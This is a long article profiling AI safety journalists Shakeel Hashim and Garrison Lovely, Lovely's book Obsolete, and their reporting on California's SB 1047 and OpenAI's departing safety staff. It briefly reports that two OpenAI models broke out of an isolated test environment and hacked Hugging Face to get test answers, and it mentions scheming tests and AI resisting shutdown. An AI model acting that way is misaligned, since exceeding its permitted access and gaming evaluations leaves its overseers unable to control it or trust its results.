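# The AI safety journalism of Shakeel Hashim (Transformer) and Garrison Lovely (Obsolete)

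## The two journalists, their publications and their views

Transformer and Obsolete are online publications about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Shakeel Hashim, a journalist in London, edits Transformer, which began as a weekly digest of AI news and now has a staff of six. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist in Brooklyn, writes Obsolete alone, and in September 2026 he published a book with the same title. Both men work from the premise that AI may become powerful enough to remake the economy and politics, and that it may be dangerous on the same scale. Few newsrooms accepted this premise when Hashim and Lovely started. The two disagree about what follows from it and about how far a journalist should go in telling readers what to do.

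Transformative AI is AI capable enough to radically reshape society. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all or nearly all of the intellectual work a human can do. The two ideas overlap, and Hashim uses them interchangeably in conversation. AI safety is the field that tries to stop such systems from causing catastrophes, including human extinction, which is known in the field as an existential risk. Many people in the field came to it through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of the movement's members and donors prioritize risks from AI.

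### Hashim and Transformer

According to Transformer's staff page, Hashim was a journalist and editor at The Economist, at the technology news site Protocol and at Finimize, which explains financial news to ordinary investors. He was also head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, and has advised many AI safety groups on communications. This communications work is relevant to judging his journalism, and he disclosed it in the 2024 post that opened Transformer to the public, adding that "the potential for bias is there".

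Hashim runs Transformer and sits on the leadership team of its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that also funds fellowships and grants for reporters who cover AI. He described its programmes in January 2025, when he was its grants director, in *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, an episode of Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP. The fellowship teaches early-career reporters about AI and journalism, then places them in a news organisation. A residency gives experienced reporters time to learn the field; one resident was moving from cryptocurrency to AI, and another was about to start covering AI in China. Grants go to freelancers and staff reporters for projects that need more time than an employer will usually allow. The centre is named after Ida Tarbell, whose investigation of Standard Oil Hashim credits with breaking up the company's monopoly.

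For about a year before Transformer became public, Hashim sent it as a private weekly summary to, by his count, hundreds of AI professionals in government, universities and nonprofits. He designed it to be quick to read, so most items get a sentence and a link, and only the bigger stories get more. Each issue covers the week's regulatory proposals, product launches and deals, then comments from interviews and opinion pieces. He complained that newsletters from news organisations relied on their own articles, while the others tended to specialise in one subject, such as funding rounds or policy.

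Alongside the first public issue of Transformer's digest, Hashim published four pieces of his own. Three covered Meta's lobbyists, racist and sexist statements by Brian Chau of the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, and the departure of safety-minded staff from OpenAI. In the fourth, an opinion piece, he called the quarrel between AI "ethics" and AI "safety" a convenient distraction for Big Tech.

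In 2025 Hashim announced "Transformer 2.0", a plan to build a newsroom. Thousands of people had signed up by then, according to Transformer. Jasper Jackson, who had worked at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, the Guardian and the New Statesman, became managing editor. Celia Ford, a neuroscientist by training who had written for Vox and Wired, became the reporter in the San Francisco Bay Area. Jamie Condliffe, a former New York Times editor, took charge of a new section for opinion pieces by outside writers. Veronica Irwin has since joined to cover policy in Washington, and Oliver Kemp to build the audience. In early features, the larger team asked whether computer chips could report their own location as a check on smuggling, whether the debate about AI's environmental impact had gone wrong, and why researchers at a British government institute had criticised tests that look for "scheming"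 (covert deception by an AI model in pursuit of its own goals). Subscribers receive two or three emails a week, one of which is still the briefing.

Transformer has become more guarded in describing its outlook as it has grown. At the public launch, Hashim called it "unashamedly opinionated", in the manner of The Economist, and wrote that he firmly believed AI to be a very big deal that needed regulation and closer scrutiny of the powerful. In Transformer's current statement of views, its editors see a "non-negligible" chance that society is on the cusp of transformative AI, and a chance that the technology will pose risks to society as a whole. They do not claim to know how likely any of this is or when it might happen, and they write that "the only correct response to the current state of AI is deep uncertainty". Staff and contributors may disagree with each other and publish their own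 opinions.

The statement no longer includes the demand for regulation, but it still includes the aim of helping decision-makers to "steer" AI's effects. The core claim commits anyone who accepts it to very little, because almost no evidence could refute a non-negligible chance. Even so, it determines which subject six people will spend their week on.

### Hashim's case against the coverage of AI

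Filan recorded the AXRP interview at a workshop for AI safety researchers shortly before the 2024 US presidential election. In it, Hashim gave two complaints as his reasons for wanting such a publication.

One was about money. The New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal all had reporters covering AI, but those Hashim talked to had far more stories than they had time to write. He blamed mainly journalism's poor finances, and partly the pace of the field, since a newspaper needs time to build a desk. Filan wondered why AI had no trade press like the one for pork farmers. Hashim was not certain, but suspected that technology had become so important that general newspapers and the big technology sites had taken over that coverage, much as newspapers had with politics. Tarbell's programmes respond to the lack of money. Hashim thinks plenty of people could do good work on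 AI if somebody paid them.

Inside the field, Hashim found a strong sense that AGI was possible and close; people at the workshop were talking about a small but real chance of it by the end of the following year. His other complaint was that most journalists seemed to him to doubt it was possible at all, and many took the forecasts for marketing. He accepts that doubt is part of a reporter's job, and that technologists have been promising to change the world for decades, often with promises that were "bullshit". He asks reporters to treat AGI as a hypothetical, even if they don't accept the forecasts, and to report on what would happen to the economy, elections and the climate if it came in two years. He also thinks the marketing theory is wrong, because in his experience the people involved mean what they say.

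Filan found it odd that magazines ran sympathetic profiles of people who expected dangerous AI soon, while their political coverage ignored the idea. He said nobody was asking whether Kamala Harris or Donald Trump would handle an AGI catastrophe better, though someone published a column on that question a few days after the recording. Hashim's explanation was that journalists treat these beliefs as interesting eccentricities. Filan compared this to profiles of Christians who expect the end times, which a reporter can write fairly without asking which candidate would hasten the Second Coming.

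Hashim's argument from sincerity answers the charge that AGI talk is a sales pitch, but it doesn't prove as much as he needs. Sincere people can be wrong, and people with shares in an AI company can sincerely hold mistaken views that benefit them. The argument from hypotheticals is stronger because it only requires the hypothetical to have a modest probability. But it doesn't settle how much space a hypothetical deserves compared with harms that have already happened, and many researchers think it deserves very little.

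Hashim told Filan that he also wants to publish good arguments that only insiders know. His example was the case for compute thresholds, rules that apply only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. He thought the case was sound but that nobody had made it briefly. Publishing such arguments is a mild form of advocacy. In the same answer, he mentioned an article he had written with Lovely about opponents' claims regarding SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

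### Lovely and Obsolete

Lovely wrote for left-wing American magazines before he covered AI. He described working at the consulting firm McKinsey in "Confessions of a McKinsey Whistleblower", a cover story for The Nation. He reports on Obsolete that it was the magazine's fourth most popular story of 2023. He has also covered prisons, psychedelics, alternatives to police and fish welfare. In *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, an interview with Nathan J. Robinson for the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, he said that AI had interested him since college.

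Lovely's best-known early piece on AI safety was *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a 2024 cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin. It opens with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, who reportedly dismissed efforts to protect humanity from extinction by AI as "speciesist", and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, who said that people should not resist being succeeded by machines. This was a shrewd opening for Jacobin's readers, because many on the left regarded talk of extinction as a fantasy of rich men in technology, and Lovely began with two such men who did not seem to mind the prospect.

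The article describes a debate with three sides, which Lovely later summarised for Patrick McKenzie in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. The AI safety community thinks AGI is possible, perhaps close, and potentially lethal. The accelerationists, or boosters, agree that it is possible, but think it will be wonderful and oppose any regulation that would impede it. The AI ethics community doubts that AGI is close or even feasible, and regards speculation about it as a distraction from present harms such as bias and misinformation. The safety and ethics camps both want to restrain the industry, though for different reasons. The ethics camp also agrees with the boosters that policy today should not be based on hypothetical catastrophes.

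Lovely's contribution was to bring corporations into the problem of controlling AI. Safety researchers had long asked whether a superintelligent machine would resist being switched off. In a passage he also posted under the title *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*, Lovely pointed out that companies are already good at continuing to do dangerous things over public objection. He argued that an AI system strong enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and that it might be easier to "unplug" the New York Stock Exchange than such a system. An advantage of this argument is that it relies only on the owners' motives and needs no assumptions about the machine's goals.

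Lovely told McKenzie about research, published since the article, on whether concern about one risk crowds out concern about another. People who read arguments about existential risk grew more worried about it without growing less worried about existing harms, which had concerned them more to begin with. News mentions of both subjects have also risen since ChatGPT appeared, with a larger rise for existential risk. He conceded that Congress has limited time even if the public's capacity for worry is large, a problem that surveys of readers cannot settle.

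The newsletter developed alongside the book, on which Lovely spent nearly three years. Its stated subject is the political economy of AI. He says the name Obsolete refers to the attempt by some of the best-funded organisations in history to build systems "that would make humanity obsolete", though he thinks it is far from clear they will succeed. Lovely published twelve posts between late October 2025 and the end of September 2026, with nothing from mid-December to early April while he finished the manuscript. They include reporting on OpenAI's restructuring, a piece on the vote by Google DeepMind's British staff to unionise, and an attack on the financial argument by Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the industry, that AI is a bubble. Much of Lovely's work appears elsewhere. He has written about AI for The New York Times, Nature, Bloomberg, The Verge, TIME and MIT Technology Review, and he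 was a reporter in residence at the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation.

### The argument of the book

The independent press OR Books published Lovely's *Obsolete: The AI Industry's Trillion-Dollar Race to Replace Us—and How to Stop It* in partnership with The Nation. In the excerpt he published on Obsolete, Lovely asks readers to picture AGI as a new kind of machine, one that produces labour, rather than the new kind of mind the term suggests. Owners have been replacing workers with equipment for centuries, as when the tractor replaced the scythe, but only up to a point, because the equipment still needed people. A machine that could do any job would remove that limit, and with it capital's dependence on workers. Lovely calls it the Obsoleting Machine, and the effort to build it the Obsoleting Project. OpenAI makes the motive explicit by defining AGI as a system that outperforms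 humans "at most economically valuable work".

McKenzie, who has spent his career in software, was not sure that "labour" was the right word for what AI produces, which he called cognition. The distinction matters because much work is physical or needs a person who can answer for it. Lovely's later Jacobin article on AI and the workplace, *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026), draws on payroll data in which Stanford economists found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16 percent in just over a year. That is a large fall, but it covers only the youngest workers in selected fields, whereas the book describes universal replacement.

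Lovely calls his own position "AI reform". He thinks AI may become extremely powerful and that the main remedy is democratic governance, not technical fixes. His position combines ideas from the three camps.

- From the safety camp he takes the belief that AGI is possible and could be catastrophic. He rejects its concentration on technical solutions.
- From the ethics camp he takes the concern with present harms and the distrust of the companies. He rejects the habit of dismissing what the technology can do.
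- With the industry he agrees that deep learning, the method behind current AI, is "incredible". He thinks the wrong people are pointing it at the wrong things for the wrong reasons.

Across these pieces, Lovely argues that competition between firms, concentrated power and a lack of accountability produce both a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide and a future system that escapes control. If he is right, the ethics and safety camps have been fighting over the effects of these conditions instead of addressing the conditions themselves.

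Lovely likewise replaces the "alignment problem", the safety field's name for the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people want, with an "Alignment Polycrisis" in four layers. The technical layer is getting machines to do what you want, and the normative layer is wanting the right things. The economic layer is that unregulated competitors will do only as much alignment as helps them compete, and the geopolitical layer is that fear of a foreign rival drives every side to cut corners. He concludes on Obsolete that solving alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient. Presumably it is not sufficient because a perfectly obedient labour machine would still put people out of work on its owner's orders, and not necessary because a society could decline to build the machine.

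Lovely wants that second possibility. While writing, he looked for moderate proposals that would not get him dismissed as naive, such as building a "pause button". He came to think that in trying to satisfy serious people he had stopped being serious himself, because only stopping, not slowing down, would avoid the harms he had listed. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Lovely responded the same day with a post headed "We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence". He wrote that the letter was a welcome step but did not go far enough.

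Lovely gave his fullest short statement of the reason in an essay for TIME that August, which he introduced in *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*. OpenAI had reported that two of its models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. Lovely called it the clearest warning yet, while noting that nobody outside the company knew exactly how it had prompted the models. His main argument did not depend on the incident. He argued that even a safe labour-replacing machine would be illegitimate, because it would affect everyone irreversibly and the public had not been asked. Work on such machines, he wrote, should not go further "without strong public buy-in and a scientific consensus on safety". The stop would therefore end if those conditions were met, and it is up to the companies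 to meet them.

Lovely does not want to stop all AI. He told McKenzie that there should be more systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and has greatly helped biology, and he wants expert agencies to regulate software as they once regulated railways, radio and drugs. McKenzie objected that people who regard the technology as an enemy make poor regulators of it. Lovely answered that the politicians who regulated nuclear power did not understand fission either, and nuclear power is very safe. McKenzie also doubted that "just turn it off" was still possible, and he pointed out that AlphaFold is also relevant to the risk of biological weapons, since knowledge of proteins can help poisoners as well as doctors. Lovely did not really reply to that point. His distinction between the AI he wants and the AI he opposes has a further difficulty, because AlphaFold came from Google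 DeepMind, one of the laboratories he wants to stop.

The book's programme depends on whether anyone could stop the project, and Lovely admits that he first had to convince himself that someone could. He writes that the enormous sums going into AGI are the best reason to think it might succeed, and also the best reason to think it inevitable. His counterexample is the Nuclear Freeze movement of the 1980s, which he credits with turning Ronald Reagan towards arms control. The movement is a precedent for public pressure changing a hostile government's mind, but the warheads belonged to two governments that could sign a treaty with each other. AGI also offers investors the prospect of a share of the world's wages, which warheads did not.

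### Reviews

Readers will find most of the published praise for the book on Lovely's own site for *Obsolete*, which naturally selects favorable quotes. Publishers Weekly called it "a disquieting debut". Marina Bolotnikova of Vox credited Lovely with rising above the "warring tribes" of the AI debate. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Lovely had interviewed for the book, endorsed it. The most surprising admirer is Greg Conti, a Princeton political theorist and a senior fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, who called it easily the most important book in the world right now. His praise is some evidence for Lovely's claim that opposition to replacing human work crosses party lines.

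Christopher Webb's review in Jacobin, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), engages with the argument at more length. Webb thinks Lovely dismantles the three camps' positions in most cases. He observes that the book looks at obsolescence from above, as a problem of political economy, whereas other recent authors have started from workers on the ground. He says the central charge, that a tiny group is trying to make everyone else obsolete, sounds tendentious at first, but he accepts it because the companies have been so candid about their aims. His reading is a friendly one, since Jacobin had put Lovely on its cover and would publish him again three weeks later.

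A hostile essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, was written before Lovely's book appeared. It casts him as one of two kinds of prophet, opposite Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has written of "machines of loving grace". The essay argues that both kinds set machines against humans, when AI is already in wide use and its meaning will depend on the uses that people design. It says, "We are still driving the story." Lovely would agree that people are in control, but he objects that very few of them are, and the essay's "we" obscures this.

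### A newsroom and an author with a programme

Hashim and Lovely both think that a possible AI catastrophe should be taken seriously, that the companies need watching, and that the feud between ethics and safety mostly benefits the industry. But Hashim has built Transformer around the first of these views and left the political conclusions to individual writers. It is written for decision-makers, and it has an opinion editor whose job is to find people who disagree. Lovely wrote his book especially for "skeptics and lefties", and he wants them to organise.

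In *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, a post from 1 December, Lovely (2026) wrote that nobody knows whether AI will keep getting better, or when it will stop. Transformer's editors are also uncertain, but they treat this as a reason to print several views, while Lovely treats it as a reason to halt a project whose results nobody could reverse. His readers at least know which way he leans, and can check whether he deals fairly with facts that don't suit his view. Transformer's leanings are harder to judge, because a newsroom that professes uncertainty reveals them mainly through the stories it chooses and the people it asks for comment.

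## Reporting on California's SB 1047 and the campaign against it

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take safety measures. Hashim and Lovely both wanted it to pass. In an article they wrote together, they accused its leading opponent, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), of lying about the bill. The accusation is easy to check because the bill's drafts and many of the firm's statements are public.

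### The bill

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any AI model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the extra training was very large and cost more than $10 million. Nobody had yet released a model big enough to qualify.

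Developers of these models had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Before training, a developer had to write a safety plan, publish a redacted version and be able to shut down any covered model it controlled. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. Developers could not stop employees from reporting dangers to the state, or punish them for doing so.

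The state Senate first passed the bill in May, by 32 votes to 1. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions, the last two from the week before the final votes. The encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives those votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

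### "Lies and deception"

In *Lies and deception*, written after the August amendments, Hashim and Lovely (2024) said that a16z had built its campaign on "misleading claims and outright lies". Two of the statements they quote come from Midha (2024), *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, a Q&A with one of a16z's partners that the firm published on 19 June. The latest published text of the bill was then the 5 June version. An Assembly committee had proposed rewriting much of the bill on 18 June, but the new text was not published until 20 June.

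Midha told readers that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes. Hashim and Lovely reply that the bill "only ever asked for 'reasonable assurance'", which the text defined as less than "full certainty or practical certainty". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis with a marked-up copy of the bill, confirms that the definition was there by 19 June. But "only ever" is wrong, because the original bill had asked developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of hazardous capabilities, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*.

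There was also a real problem behind Midha's complaint. The 5 June text exempted developers from most of their duties if they could give this assurance before training, when there was no model to test. The committee strongly supported the bill, but accepted the California Chamber of Commerce's argument that this put developers in "an impossible position" and removed the exemption. Rather than make that argument, Midha described a standard of proof that the bill did not contain.

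The second claim was that the bill would kill open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify, because developers cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Hashim and Lovely answer by quoting Wiener that the bill "has never required" developers to be able to switch off derivative models they no longer control. Wiener's full phrase in the letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), was "we believe the bill has never required", and he added that a recent amendment had made the point "crystal clear".

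The 5 June text limited the shutdown requirement to machines controlled by the developer or by a computing cluster's operator. The rewrite later that month required a developer to be able to shut down the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Only the third item was limited to what the developer controlled. A court would probably still have sided with Wiener, because an unmodified copy counted as a derivative under the text and the committee had assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would contain no kill switch. The legislature added the missing limit in August. The claim that the requirement covered models outside a developer's control was therefore wrong by the time Hashim and Lovely published, but it had been arguable for the two months before the August amendment.

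Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published two days before the veto, reviews four disputed claims and reaches much the same view. It finds that opponents misrepresented the standard of proof, the meaning of perjury and the range of companies affected, but it calls the kill-switch claim "more ambiguous". It also raises a better open-source objection, which Hashim and Lovely do not discuss. People can strip the safeguards from an open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might decide that a developer who released a dangerous one failed to take reasonable care.

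The joint article is wrong about liability. The interviewer in the a16z Q&A said that the bill would "impose civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers". Hashim and Lovely object that the firm did not mention that this liability applied only to "people who intentionally lie to the government". Those words are Wiener's, but he was describing only criminal liability and addressed civil liability separately. Even under the June version of the bill, the attorney general could have sued a developer for breaking the rules where this caused harm or an imminent threat, without showing that anybody had lied. The final text makes this clear by listing what a court should consider in deciding "whether the developer exercised reasonable care". Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, published after the veto, correctly states that companies could owe damages if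 they had not taken reasonable care.

The sentence they attacked was accurate when a16z published it. Until August, the bill required company officers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and the introduction to the Q&A said that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" could lead to jail. A much better target came a few lines later, when Midha warned of criminal liability "when downstream users do something bad" and of founders who would "risk jail time". The bill did not make developers criminally liable for what users did.

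Hashim and Lovely are mostly right about startups. They point out that training runs of more than $100 million are "hardly the domain of small companies". Midha had asked whether that figure would include salaries and data, but the bill already specified that it counted computing power at market prices. His firm, a16z, made a more careful case in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Wiener dated 2 August. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". The fine-tuning rule had no minimum cost until the legislature added one later that month, but it applied only above 3 × 10^25 operations. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, that much fine-tuning would cost about $30 million.

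Ramaswamy also misread the definition of a developer when he wrote that practically anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law. And he counted three existing models as over the fine-tuning threshold, although that computing power had gone into their original training. His best point was that some startups are rich, as several of a16z's own had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. A young company can still afford an auditor, so part of the disagreement was over what counts as a startup.

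The last claim was that Wiener had written the bill without "serious collaboration" from AI developers, investors or researchers. Hashim and Lovely cite the contribution of Dan Hendrycks, whom they describe as an accomplished researcher behind some of the leading AI tests. Hendrycks did help, but the article does not mention that he directs the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored SB 1047. They also cite the later support of more than a hundred employees of AI companies, which doesn't show who helped to draft the bill. Better evidence against the claim was available. Wiener had published an outline in September 2023 to invite comments and had approached the startup incubator Y Combinator that year. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, an industry critic of the bill recalled that he and others had talked to Wiener's office early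 on. They were not satisfied with the changes, but his account contradicts the claim that Wiener had not consulted the industry.

### From a16z to Pelosi

The most original part of the article traces how the bill's opponents repeated and cited one another. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor often called the "godmother of AI", wrote in Fortune that the kill switch would "devastate the open-source community". She did not disclose that a16z had invested in her company. Members of Congress including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna then wrote to Newsom against the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited Li and the members of Congress when she announced her opposition, and OpenAI cited Pelosi and the members in its own letter opposing the bill. Hashim and Lovely argue that by then, claims that began with an investor carried the authority of Li and Pelosi.

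Citations support the later links in this chain, but the evidence for the link from a16z to Li is similar wording and a shared financial interest. Li could have found the argument elsewhere, since the Chamber of Commerce was already making it to the Assembly in June. Carnegie Endowment (2024) also records a practical version of her worry, that other developers would not build on models that might be switched off. It is fair to criticize her for not disclosing the investment, wherever her opinions came from.

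The article also accuses the members of Congress of lying when they said the bill required companies to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) "which does not yet exist". It quotes one of the bill's sponsors, who replied that the guidance existed and that the bill did not require anyone to follow it. The accusation was harsh, because both parts of the members' claim had some basis. The 5 June text had told developers to "implement all covered guidance", including NIST's. A rewrite later that month only required developers to consider the guidance, so the members were criticising an old draft. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, conceded to Lofgren on 11 August that NIST had not issued the final version of its guidance, but pointed to a detailed draft.

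### Whether a16z lied

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. Midha made his claims before Wiener sent his corrections. Ramaswamy's August letter shows that the firm's lawyers had read the definition of "reasonable assurance", because he quotes it and complains that it is vague. Anyone at a16z who went on telling the public that the bill demanded certainty would have had little excuse. But the joint article does not date the firm's statements or separate those made before Wiener's corrections from those made after.

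Its best evidence of bad faith concerns a separate claim. In 2023 a16z told President Biden that researchers had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes, whose workings nobody understands. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later retracted this but left the claim pinned to the top of his Twitter page. Hashim and Lovely call the retraction "confessing the lie", but Casado had only admitted to being wrong. Leaving the claim pinned does suggest that he didn't much care that it was wrong. Brookings used the word "misrepresentations", which the record supports. Hashim and Lovely asked a16z and Casado for comment and received no reply.

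### The case against the bill

Ramaswamy's letter contains arguments that are not in the joint article. He thought that officers who had to swear to the size of future risks would protect themselves by listing every conceivable danger, which would make the lists useless. He warned that a kill switch might give hackers a way in. He also argued that existing laws already banned the worst harms, such as making biological weapons, so the state should punish people who misuse AI rather than its developers. Finally, he questioned Wiener's assurance that the bill would reach every developer doing business in California, and the bill's definition of a developer contains no such condition.

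By the end of August, the legislature had addressed several of his complaints. It added the words about control and the minimum cost for fine-tuning, replaced perjury with civil penalties, and dropped a proposed new regulator, whose discretion had worried him. The final bill also exempted safety plans and audits from public-records requests. Hashim and Lovely give readers no sense that some of a16z's objections were good enough for the legislature to act on.

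They do acknowledge that there was "a reasonable case" against SB 1047, and name the writers Timothy Lee and Dean Ball as good-faith critics, but they don't describe either man's objections. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, a post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball argued that the bill was sweeping, although its supporters repeatedly called it "light touch". He noted that public debate focused almost entirely on liability and hardly covered the bill's requirement that data centres record the identity and payment details of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. He thought the bill was "biting off more than it could chew" and that Newsom was wise to veto it.

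Newsom gave two reasons for his veto. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, quotes his objection that the bill would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, even if nobody was using it for anything risky. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill* quotes his second objection, that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could create "a false sense of security". These objections, that the bill covered too much and too little, are consistent if a model's size is the wrong test. The Assembly committee had also thought that a smaller model, with a tenth of the computing power, might one day cause a critical harm, and it gave regulators the power to change the computing threshold.

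### Interviews, and explanations of the veto

Lovely reported on the bill in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), which The Nation published before the final votes. Wiener told him he would rather have "one strong federal law" but didn't expect Congress to pass one. Wiener was also reluctant to give up the power to act before a disaster, which Anthropic wanted removed, though according to Brookings he later gave up most of it. A researcher at a leading AI company wrote to Lovely that safety colleagues there seemed to support the bill and were annoyed with Anthropic. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral. Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, said that the people deciding how safe AI should be could "fit in a minivan".

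Lovely's named interviewees had all sponsored or written the bill, while he represents the industry through two unnamed lobbyists. He did use the sponsors to test their opponents' charge that the bill was about science fiction. Three sponsors told him separately that they were worried about catastrophes well short of human extinction. The bill's $500 million threshold fits that concern better than it fits the opponents' charge.

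Both men blamed the veto on money and influence. Transformer reported that a16z had hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist, and that Ron Conway, a Democratic donor with stakes in several AI companies, had reportedly fought hard against the bill. It concluded that Newsom could not risk offending such people because he had presidential ambitions. In Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, Lovely wrote that the industry does not want to be liable for the harm its models cause but cannot admit this, so it finds other arguments. He noted that Newsom announced a new board of AI advisers on the day of the veto, with Li listed first.

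Lovely also had an essay in The New York Times that day. In October, he set out the evidence on public opinion and donations in The Guardian. Six statewide polls had found strong majorities for the bill. He acknowledged that groups sympathetic to it had commissioned or run all of them, but 62 percent of Californians still supported it when one pollster let an opponent help write the arguments against. He calculated that Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna had taken more than $4 million from the industry over their careers. He also asked Pelosi's office about her husband's holdings in technology companies, worth between $16 million and $80 million, and printed its reply that she owned no stocks herself.

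This evidence shows that the bill's opponents had money and access, but not why Newsom made his decision. KQED reported that people in the industry lobbied his office heavily on both sides, as did Hollywood, and the actors' union wanted him to sign. By his own count, he signed 17 other AI bills that session. Transformer's article ended by declaring that he "stands with the billionaires, not the people", though its editors now profess deep uncertainty.

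### SB 53 and the industry's campaign money

In December 2024 Casado told an audience that he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate on regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*). His firm did not withdraw from the debate. Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which Transformer covered and Newsom signed that September. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it has no shutdown rule and does not make developers pay damages for a catastrophe. Newsom's decision to sign it fits Lovely's claim that liability was what the companies could not accept, and counts against the broader idea that he would block any safety law the industry disliked.

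In 2026 both outlets followed the industry's political spending. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, and a16z is among its main funders. Its linked nonprofit, Build American AI, pays for advertising about AI policy. Leading the Future set out to defeat Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written New York's AI safety law. Bores and Wiener have since joined an Illinois legislator in asking the leading companies for an independently verified agreement to pace their work, according to the California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*.

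*The Precautionary Empire*, by a16z, describes the firm's political programme as a defence of new companies against advocacy groups. Some members of these groups, it says, sincerely want to protect the public, while others want to protect the market share of established firms. Lovely had already answered this argument in The Nation, where he noted that a16z, the self-described champion of "little tech", had a stake in OpenAI and a co-founder on Facebook's board.

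## Reporting on OpenAI's departing staff and its restructuring

Transformer and Obsolete have both covered OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, since 2024. They reported first on its departing safety staff, then on its attempt to become a more ordinary company.

### The people who left

In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", in a remark quoted by the technology site TNW. In October Lovely reported that Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for AGI, had resigned and that the company was disbanding his team too. Lovely called him one of the last of the "old guard" on safety. The next day Fortune published Meyer (2024), *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. Three weeks later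 Transformer used almost the same headline for the departure of Richard Ngo, who said it had become "harder for me to trust that my work here would benefit the world".

People leave a fast-growing company for many reasons, so a run of resignations is weak evidence about its safety. Brundage said he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. Ngo's statement counts for more because he gave distrust as his reason. The day after Ngo resigned, Hashim wrote about early emails between OpenAI's founders. In them, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever questioned the intentions of a third founder, Sam Altman, as early as 2017, six years before the board fired Altman as chief executive and took him back within days. The emails came from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, so readers saw a selection that suited an opponent.

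Lovely's next departure story, *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, appeared in Obsolete in April 2025. It concerned Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had run the team that assesses whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe. Candela had given up that job weeks earlier but stayed at OpenAI in a new role, describing himself as "an intern". Lovely quoted his announcement near the top, but anyone who read only the headline would have thought that Candela had left the company.

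In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the work of its team assessing catastrophic model risks among existing teams. In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company denied to TNW that it had disbanded the team, but described separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety.

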